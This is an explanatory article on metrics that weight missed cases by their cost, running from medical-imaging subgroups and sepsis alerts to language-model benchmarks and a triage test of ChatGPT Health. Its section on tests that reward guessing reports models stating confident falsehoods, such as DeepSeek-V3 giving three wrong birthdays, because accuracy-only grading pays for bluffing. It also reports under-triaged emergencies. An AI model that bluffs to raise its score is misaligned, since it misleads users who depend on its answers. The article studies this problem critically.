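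Machine-learning researchers call this hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, so the team labelled the test images for drains and measured the model's performance on each group separately.

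| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall result mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. The drain is a shortcut, like the after-hours line in the clinic's messages, but it also marks the patients who least need the software.

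A model can do worse on a subgroup even when it hasn't learned a shortcut. A model for detecting hip fractures had an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but it caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the cases. It also caught 91.1% of fractures of the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13%. These rates are still high, but they show that an average can hide worse performance on the cases where doctors most need help.

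Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but they may leave some out. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare group. Software can sort similar cases into clusters and compare their error rates. For collapsed lungs, clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did, but it failed to separate the known groups in a set of bone X-rays.

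Later work has improved the automatic search and identified another limit. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used the search to study why models detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than the other. The gap was clear in the original data but no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the number of chest drains, which suggests that drains had caused much of it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that clustering usually relies on a network's internal features, and that training tends to remove details from them that don't help predict the label. A difference in image quality could therefore cause errors without appearing in the features the search uses.

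### Training for the group with the highest loss

Once the clinic knows the subgroups, it can use group distributionally robust optimisation, which replaces the average over all messages with

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and then updates the model. The following invented comparison shows how this changes the choice of model.

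| Group | Messages | Average loss of Model C | Average loss of Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Strokes | 20 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Other urgent messages | 180 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| All messages | 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Ordinary training selects Model C because its average loss is lower, but worst-group training selects Model D because its highest group loss is 1.80, compared with 3.00 for Model C.

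Large networks can weaken this method just as they weaken class weights. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who adapted it to neural networks in 2019, found that a network could fit every group in the training data almost perfectly and still do badly on the worst group in new data. When they added a stronger L2 penalty or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

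The method also needs a group label for each training example, and archives rarely record one. For an experiment on the chest-drain shortcut, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had drain labels for only part of a large X-ray collection, so it trained a second model to label the rest and discarded the images whose predicted labels were uncertain. The clinic could instead use clusters of similar messages as its groups, but it would then protect only the subgroups the clustering found.

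The group with the highest loss is also not always the one at greatest risk. If messages about tiredness were urgent half the time and nothing in the text distinguished the urgent ones, their average log loss could never fall below 0.69. Once the loss on strokes fell below that, reducing it further would not improve the worst-group objective, even if a missed stroke did far more harm. The clinic would then do better to give strokes a higher weight based on that harm, and to check separately how many strokes its model catches.

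## Metrics that count a missed case at its cost

Once the clinic has trained several models, it needs a metric to choose between them. Every common metric gives missed cases and false alarms some relative weight, even if nobody chose that weight. So a clinic that has decided to count a missed case 20 times as much as a false alarm can still pick the wrong model if its metric implies a different ratio.

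### Net benefit

Net benefit makes the weight explicit. It counts the urgent messages a model catches, subtracts the false alarms weighted by their relative cost, and divides by the number of messages $n$. With $TP$ for caught urgent messages (true positives) and $FP$ for false alarms,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the decision threshold, and $c/(1-c)$ equals $1/r$. At $r = 20$, each false alarm cancels a twentieth of a caught case. Model B catches 160 urgent messages and raises 600 false alarms, so its net benefit is

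$$\frac{160}{10{,}000} - \frac{600}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{20} = 0.016 - 0.003 = 0.013$$

Flagging no messages has a net benefit of 0, and flagging every message has a net benefit of −0.029. A perfect model would score 0.020, the prevalence. Model B is therefore worth as much to the clinic as a model that catches 130 of the 200 urgent messages with no false alarms.

At a fixed $r$, net benefit ranks models in the same order as the total cost of their errors, $C$, because it equals the prevalence minus $C/(rn)$. For Model B this is 0.020 − 1,400/200,000 = 0.013, as before. Net benefit is easier to interpret than the total cost because it doesn't grow with the length of the queue, and a negative value means the clinic would do better to flag nothing.

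### Decision curves

Staff may not agree that $r$ is 20. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit against the threshold. At each threshold, the analyst flags every case whose predicted probability is above it, weights false alarms according to that threshold, and compares the net benefit with that of flagging everyone and flagging no one.

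Suppose the clinic compares Model B with a new Model E. Model E sorts messages into the three kinds from the earlier cost-weighting example. It gives a probability of 53.5% to the 200 messages that mention an emergency symptom, 6% to the 800 that mention only a milder new symptom, and 0.5% to the other 9,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume Model B outputs only two probabilities, 21% for the 760 messages it flags and 0.43% for the rest. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

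| Threshold | Cost ratio $r$ | Model B | Model E | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 99 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0101 |
| 4.8% | 20 | 0.0130 | 0.0113 | −0.029 |
| 9.1% | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | −0.078 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0084 | −0.225 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.0014 | −0.960 |

The two curves cross at a threshold of about 9.5%, so Model B is better at every ratio in the earlier range of 10 to 50. The clinic can therefore choose Model B without agreeing on an exact value of $r$.

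The method is less helpful when curves cross within the plausible range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues note that analysts don't usually average the curve over a range of thresholds, partly because the average has no clear interpretation.

### Accuracy, F1 and the precision-recall curve

Accuracy corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where $r = 1$. There, a model's accuracy is its net benefit plus the share of routine messages. Model E's accuracy is 98.14%, and Model B's is 98%, which is also the accuracy of flagging nothing. Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer screening to show what weighting missed cases and false alarms equally would mean. A missed cancer can kill the patient, and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, but accuracy counts each as one error.

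Many developers use the F1 score for rare classes. It combines precision and sensitivity and ignores the routine messages that a model correctly leaves alone. If a model flags $K$ messages and the queue contains $P$ urgent ones,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{K + P}$$

Flagging one more message that has probability $p$ of being urgent adds $2p$ to the top of the F1 fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore rises only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. Model B's F1 is 320/960, or 0.333, so flagging another message improves it only if that message is more than 16.7% likely to be urgent. This threshold implies a cost ratio of 5. For a model with an F1 of 0.9, the implied ratio would be about 1.2.

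A clinic that maximises F1 thus treats missed cases as less serious when its model is better, even though the harm to patients is the same. Model E has an F1 of 0.535 if it flags only the 200 messages about emergency symptoms, and 0.258 if it also flags the 800 about milder ones. To maximise F1, the clinic would leave those 800 in the queue, which at $r = 20$ would raise the total cost from 1,745 to 1,953.

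The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold moves, and many developers report the area under it. A common estimate of this area is average precision. To calculate it, the analyst ranks the messages by score, finds the precision at the position of each urgent message, and averages these values.

Suppose the top nine messages in a ranking are urgent and the tenth is routine. Swapping the ninth and tenth lowers the precision at the ninth urgent message from 100% to 90%. If the 155th urgent message is at position 999 and swaps with a routine message at position 1,000, the precision at that urgent message falls only from 15.52% to 15.50%. The swap near the top therefore counts more than 600 times as much. But if staff will open about 1,000 messages, the order of the top ten barely matters to patients, while the swap near position 1,000 could decide whether anyone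 reads an urgent message in time.

Matthew McDermott and colleagues analysed this weighting in 2024 and rejected the common advice that the precision-recall area is generally better than AUC for rare classes. They also warned that the metric can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the condition is more common. In their second 2025 paper, Flores and colleagues note that the metric has been criticised for lacking a clear theoretical justification.

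### AUC and the costs hidden in a model's scores

Because AUC measures only ranking, it seems to involve no costs at all, but in 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that it does. To state his result, let a false alarm cost $c$ and a missed case cost $1-c$, which keeps their ratio at $r$. The regret $R(c)$ is the average cost per message when the clinic flags everything above $c$. As Flores and colleagues write the result, a calibrated model at prevalence $\pi$ has

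$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(s)]}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a randomly chosen message. The formula averages regret over many thresholds, and it takes those thresholds from the model's own predictions.

Model E gives 90% of the messages a score of 0.5%, so 90% of the weight in its AUC falls on a cost ratio of 199. Another 8% falls on a ratio of about 16, and 2% on 0.9. Its average regret is 0.00534 and its AUC is 0.864. For Model B, 92% of the weight falls on a ratio of 230 and the rest on 3.75. Its AUC is 0.869. A clinic that compares the two AUCs is using a different set of cost ratios for each model, and neither set includes 20.

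Hand objects that a model learns how likely an outcome is, not how bad it would be to miss it. Flores and colleagues add that rare outcomes are often worse than common ones, so an outcome's frequency is a poor guide to how bad it is.

AUC also doesn't measure calibration. If the clinic rebalanced Model E to equal class sizes and forgot to convert the scores back, its lowest score would be 19.8%. A threshold of 4.8% would then flag the whole queue, giving a net benefit of −0.029, but the AUC would still be 0.864.

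Ranking metrics do suit a service that can handle only a fixed number of cases. If staff can open exactly $K$ messages, every model makes $K - TP$ false alarms and misses $P - TP$ urgent messages, so the total cost of these errors is

$$c(K-TP) + (1-c)(P-TP) = cK + (1-c)P - TP$$

Only $TP$ differs between models, so whatever $r$ is, the clinic should choose the model with the largest number of urgent messages in its top $K$. If $K$ changes from day to day, Flores and colleagues consider AUC a reasonable choice. They trace AUC from wartime radar research through psychology and radiology to machine learning, where it became popular at a time when many methods produced badly calibrated scores and developers wanted to measure only ranking.

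### Brier score and log loss as averages over costs

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Both are averages of regret over many cost ratios. Emir Shuford and colleagues derived this in 1966, and Mark Schervish clarified the interpretation in 1989.

The result follows from looking at one message with score $s$. Suppose the threshold $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The clinic misses an urgent message when $c$ is above $s$, which costs $1-c$. It raises a false alarm on a routine message when $c$ is below $s$, which costs $c$. The average costs are

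$$\text{urgent:}\ \int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{routine:}\ \int_0^s c\,dc = \frac{s^2}{2}$$

The Brier score is the average of $(1-s)^2$ over urgent messages and $s^2$ over routine ones, so the average regret is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state that the two are equal, but the last line of the proof in their appendix contains the missing factor of two. The error doesn't change which model scores better, but anyone who reads the regret directly from the score will get twice the actual value.

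Weighting each threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$ gives log loss, because the same integrals then equal $-\ln s$ for an urgent message and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a routine one.

These averages include many ratios that the clinic would never use. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and only 7% on ratios between 10 and 50. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, so the range from 10 to 50 gets the same weight as the range from 1,000 to 5,000. This makes log loss more sensitive than the Brier score to extreme ratios.

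The next table gives the scores of the clinic's two models.

| Metric | Model B | Model E | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 98.0% | 98.1% | E |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.333 | 0.535 | E |
| Average precision | 0.17 | 0.33 | E |
| AUC | 0.869 | 0.864 | B |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0166 | 0.0140 | E |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.060 | E |
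| Net benefit at $r = 20$ | 0.0130 | 0.0113 | B |

A clinic that relied on any of the five metrics on which Model E does better would choose Model E, and its errors would cost 1,745 instead of 1,400. Model E does better on those metrics because it clearly separates the 200 messages about emergency symptoms from the rest. At $r = 20$ the clinic flags those messages anyway, so it gains nothing from the extra certainty.

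### The dispute over the Brier score

In 2017, Melissa Assel, Daniel Sjoberg and Andrew Vickers published the best-known criticism of the Brier score in medicine. They argued that it can give a worse test a better score because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 simulation with a million samples and a disease prevalence of 20%. The table shows four of the eight strategies.

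| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Assume everyone is ill | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Assume nobody is ill | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Assuming that nobody is ill has a better Brier score than using the highly sensitive test. But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit and assuming that nobody is ill has the lowest.

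Part of this contrast arises because the simulation scores a yes-or-no test by treating a positive result as a 100% probability of disease and a negative one as 0%. The figures fit a sensitive test that catches 95% of ill patients and wrongly flags half of the healthy ones, so a positive result means a 32% chance of disease and a negative one 2.4%. With those probabilities, the sensitive test's Brier score falls to 0.139, which is better than the 0.16 for telling every patient that their risk is 20%. But the specific test, corrected in the same way, scores 0.117, which is better still, so Assel's criticism holds even with better calibration.

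The answer that Flores and colleagues propose is to average only over thresholds that people consider plausible. The analyst picks a lowest threshold $a$ and a highest threshold $b$ and moves any score outside the range to the nearest end, an operation known as clipping. With the factor of two restored, the average regret over the range is

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\text{clip}(s)\big)^2 - \big(y-\text{clip}(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

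For ratios from 10 to 50, $a$ is 2.0% and $b$ is 9.1%. Scores of 30% and 90% both become 9.1%, because the clinic would flag both messages at every ratio in the range. Model B's average regret is 0.0071 and Model E's is 0.0084, so Model B ranks higher, as it does under net benefit. When $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the ranking reverses, with averages of 0.0083 for Model B and 0.0070 for Model E.

The last column of the simulation table contains the paper's bounded scores, which are twice the average regret. Assuming that everyone is ill, for example, has a regret of 0.80 times the threshold, which averages 0.10 between 5% and 20%. The bounded score ranks the eight strategies in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. The main exception is assuming that everyone is ill, which ranks lower because its net benefit falls to zero at 20%. One row of the full table looks suspicious because the test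 labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one labelled as underestimating risk, 0.17 against 0.15. That can't happen if the two tests rank patients identically, as their equal AUCs suggest.

Flores's team also applied the method to decisions about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The team trained a model with an internal threshold of 2% and compared it with a standard version of the same model and two logistic regressions. The modified model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but its bounded Brier score between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs. This result comes from one dataset, but it confirms that the choice of range can reverse a ranking on real patients.

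Bounded scores require model outputs that people can use as probabilities, and someone has to justify the range. They also don't reflect errors that leave every decision in the range unchanged. A model could give a stroke a probability of 15% instead of 90% without worsening its bounded score, which would matter if the clinic later used the probabilities to decide which flagged message to open first.

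Average regret and average net benefit also suit slightly different disagreements among patients. Regret suits patients who agree on how bad a missed cancer is but differ over how much they mind the treatment, while net benefit holds the value of a caught case fixed. The two differ by a factor of $1-c$, so they give nearly the same result over the clinic's narrow range.

### What researchers report

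Flores and colleagues' machine-assisted survey of 2,610 conference papers from 2024 suggests that researchers seldom use cost-based metrics. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The survey team estimated that fewer than 15% of papers overall, and fewer than 5% at ICML, used proper scoring rules.

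The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, extracted them from the text of each paper, a larger model confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers themselves. The figures for proper scoring rules are much less reliable. The researchers instructed the model to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but the list of metric names it could enter in its final answer included neither, so the count may have missed some papers that used them.

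### When the prevalence changes

Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so accuracies from two different populations aren't comparable. The second 2025 paper by Flores and colleagues addresses this weakness. Model B catches 80% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 6.1% of routine ones. If it kept those rates, its accuracy would be 93.7% at a prevalence of 1% and 92.8% at 8%. The accuracy of Model A, which flags nothing, would fall from 99% to 92%. Model A would therefore look better than Model B at 1% and worse at 8%, although neither model had changed.

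If the clinic knows the new prevalence, it can reweight its existing test messages. To go from 2% to 8%, it counts each urgent message four times and each routine message 0.94 times, and applies the usual prevalence correction to the model's probabilities. Model B's two probabilities become 53% and 1.8%, so a threshold of 4.8% still flags the same messages. Its net benefit at $r = 20$ rises to 0.061, compared with 0.034 for flagging everyone. The increase is mostly because there are more urgent messages to catch, so the clinic should compare models only at the same prevalence.

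Often the clinic knows only a range for the prevalence. Flores and colleagues then ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values and average net benefit over the values in between. They space these values evenly in log odds because the prevalence of a disease can differ tenfold between populations. If the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000. The average is still in units of caught cases. It is a version of log loss with clipped scores, so a program can calculate it in one pass through the test set.

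The paper also shows that the AUC of a calibrated model is an average of its accuracy over different prevalences, and again the model's own scores determine which prevalences count. The printed theorem multiplies this average by one half, which can't be right, because a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of 1 at every prevalence.

As an example, the researchers examined predictions of death in intensive care, using a public sample of US hospital data. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The researchers could compare the sizes of these two effects because their score measures ranking and calibration in the same units, whereas an AUC and a separate calibration error can't be added together. They warn that the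 sample is too small to generalise from, since only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died.

Like the prevalence correction, the method works only under label shift. It also holds the cost ratio constant. Averaging over both costs and prevalence is possible, but the formulas become hard to calculate and interpret.

### Tests that reward guessing

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, typically gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing can't lower the score, however small $p$ is.

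Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models continue to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On their account, the first stage of training makes some such errors likely, because isolated facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. Later stages could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers who compare models by accuracy have a reason not to do this.

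To remove this incentive, they propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns more than abstaining only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t$$

The average score per question is the formula for net benefit, with right answers as caught cases, wrong answers as false alarms and $t$ as the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a confidence level of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

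Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers for certain and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on all 40 and gets 68 right and 32 wrong overall, on average. The other abstains on all 40 and scores 60. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesser wins with 68 points. With $t$ at 50%, its score falls to 36, and with $t$ at 75%, it falls to −28.

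Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with some false claims. School examinations have dealt with this problem for longer by subtracting points for wrong answers, as in India's JEE, an engineering entrance examination, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

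*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, calls a test that states its penalties an "open rubric" evaluation. It recommends adding such rules to existing benchmarks, since separate tests of hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards that developers watch. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every level of $t$ by changing how often it abstains. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes for the code behind the *Nature* article, describes a test of this approach in which four models answered 4,326 short factual questions under different instructions about when to abstain.

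### Objections to penalties for wrong answers

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on who will use the answer. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a wrong software patch may do little harm if automatic tests catch it. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark. They argue that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if everyone knows it. A known penalty makes scores comparable, but a hospital choosing a model would still need results scored with a penalty that matches the harm errors would cause there.

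Dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also penalizes a date that is one day off as much as an invented court case, and it has no category for an answer that hedges, omits a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call this division a "false trichotomy", though they think it is better than scoring answers only as right or wrong.

A penalised score also mixes knowledge with self-assessment, since a model could score badly because it knows little or because it is overconfident. Someone who wants to measure knowledge alone may prefer plain accuracy. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately avoids the problem. SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, already records all three, so anyone can apply a penalty afterwards. A few benchmarks build the penalty into the main score. AA-Omniscience, which the testing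 company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model still gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The algebra proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how strongly leaderboards influence the way developers train models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. A better-behaved model is therefore possible, but new scoring rules may not be enough to produce one.

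There is more direct evidence about right-or-wrong rewards during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that such rewards often make a model's confidence less reliable and increase its wrong answers on other kinds of problems. In their alternative, the model states its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and the reward includes a Brier score:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

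Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. When the stated confidence matches the true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration. Because $p^2$ is never negative, the reward teaches the model to give a guess with low confidence instead of withholding it. A user or a program can then apply a threshold that fits how serious a mistake would be.

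Grading factual questions differently won't remove every reward for bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about benchmarks and adds that people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A model trained on their preferences can therefore learn to sound certain even if every benchmark penalises wrong answers.

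## Tests of medical tools on urgent cases

Hospitals use software to look for patients who are becoming seriously ill, and millions of people ask chatbots how soon they need a doctor. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool on urgent cases. The miss rate they measured varied widely with how they defined an urgent case, when the tool had to answer, and what form the answer had to take.

### An alert for sepsis

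Sepsis is an organ-damaging reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a US company that makes software for medical records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at its own medical centre, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 or higher, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases, missed the other 1,709 (67%) and raised 6,128 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.63.

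On these counts, the alerts are better than flagging nobody and better than flagging everybody if a missed case is between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. At the message clinic's ratio of 20, treating every patient as a possible sepsis case would have led to less total harm than following the model.

The sepsis patients the model flagged also included some whom clinicians were already treating. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one such patient.

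Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but considers its reliance on billing codes alone an imprecise way to define sepsis, and not the definition that matters to patients. A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis, but not the hour it began, which an early warning depends on.

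### Predictions made before clinicians acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the model detected sepsis before clinicians did. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, of which 3,766 met either of two official US definitions of sepsis. For each sepsis patient, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition.

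| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the definition and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave clinicians no useful information. The high figures in the first row come largely from what Kamran and colleagues call label leakage, in which the model's inputs include signs that clinicians have already recognised the illness.

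The orders are only a proxy for suspicion of sepsis, since a clinician can order a lactate test without seriously suspecting it. Patients' records also contained less data that early, which would lower any model's performance. The AUC was 0.61 when the researchers cut off the scores at the first order for fluids alone, and 0.53 when they cut them off at the first order for blood cultures alone.

Epic's spokesperson replied in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and published positive effects on patients. Both claims could be true, because an alert that adds no new information might still prompt staff to treat a patient sooner, and a study of outcomes measures the alert and the staff's response together. Hospitals also differ, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction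 Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

### The second version and its label

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a more flexible model and can be tuned to each health system's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters from after the systems had started using it, and 7,401 of the patients developed sepsis. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases.

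| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. Even so, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to check between four and eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's.

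The sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that time. These exclusions removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting those patients as missed would lower sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. An early warning could not have helped those patients much, but a hospital needs the lower figures to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will flag.

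According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3 as their reference standard. It requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis. A correct alert for that patient would therefore have counted as a false alarm, even though an alert could help such a patient most.

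The label can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At two of the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before that point. Eight cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a model can predict this label a few hours ahead and still alert staff later than they would want.

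### ChatGPT Health and 60 written cases

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month on 60 short written cases. The cases covered 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms.

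Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct answers on a four-level scale, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
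| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department. The paper's abstract gives 35% and 48% in a sentence about dangerous failures, but these are the shares of correct answers.

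The 52% comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the model identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the model's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 17%, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

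The comments from friends or relatives could be falsely reassuring or falsely alarming. They mattered mainly in the other half of the vignettes, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% of those without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Nearly all shifts that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. The result shows that irrelevant remarks can change a borderline recommendation, but not that reassurance made the model miss clear emergencies.

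Failures were less predictable for another safeguard, a banner with a crisis line that ChatGPT Health can show when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient with such thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

### How much the answer format matters

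Ramaswamy and colleagues made the model choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They wanted answers they could score without ambiguity, but acknowledge that an ordinary conversation might produce more hedged advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these rules affect the results.

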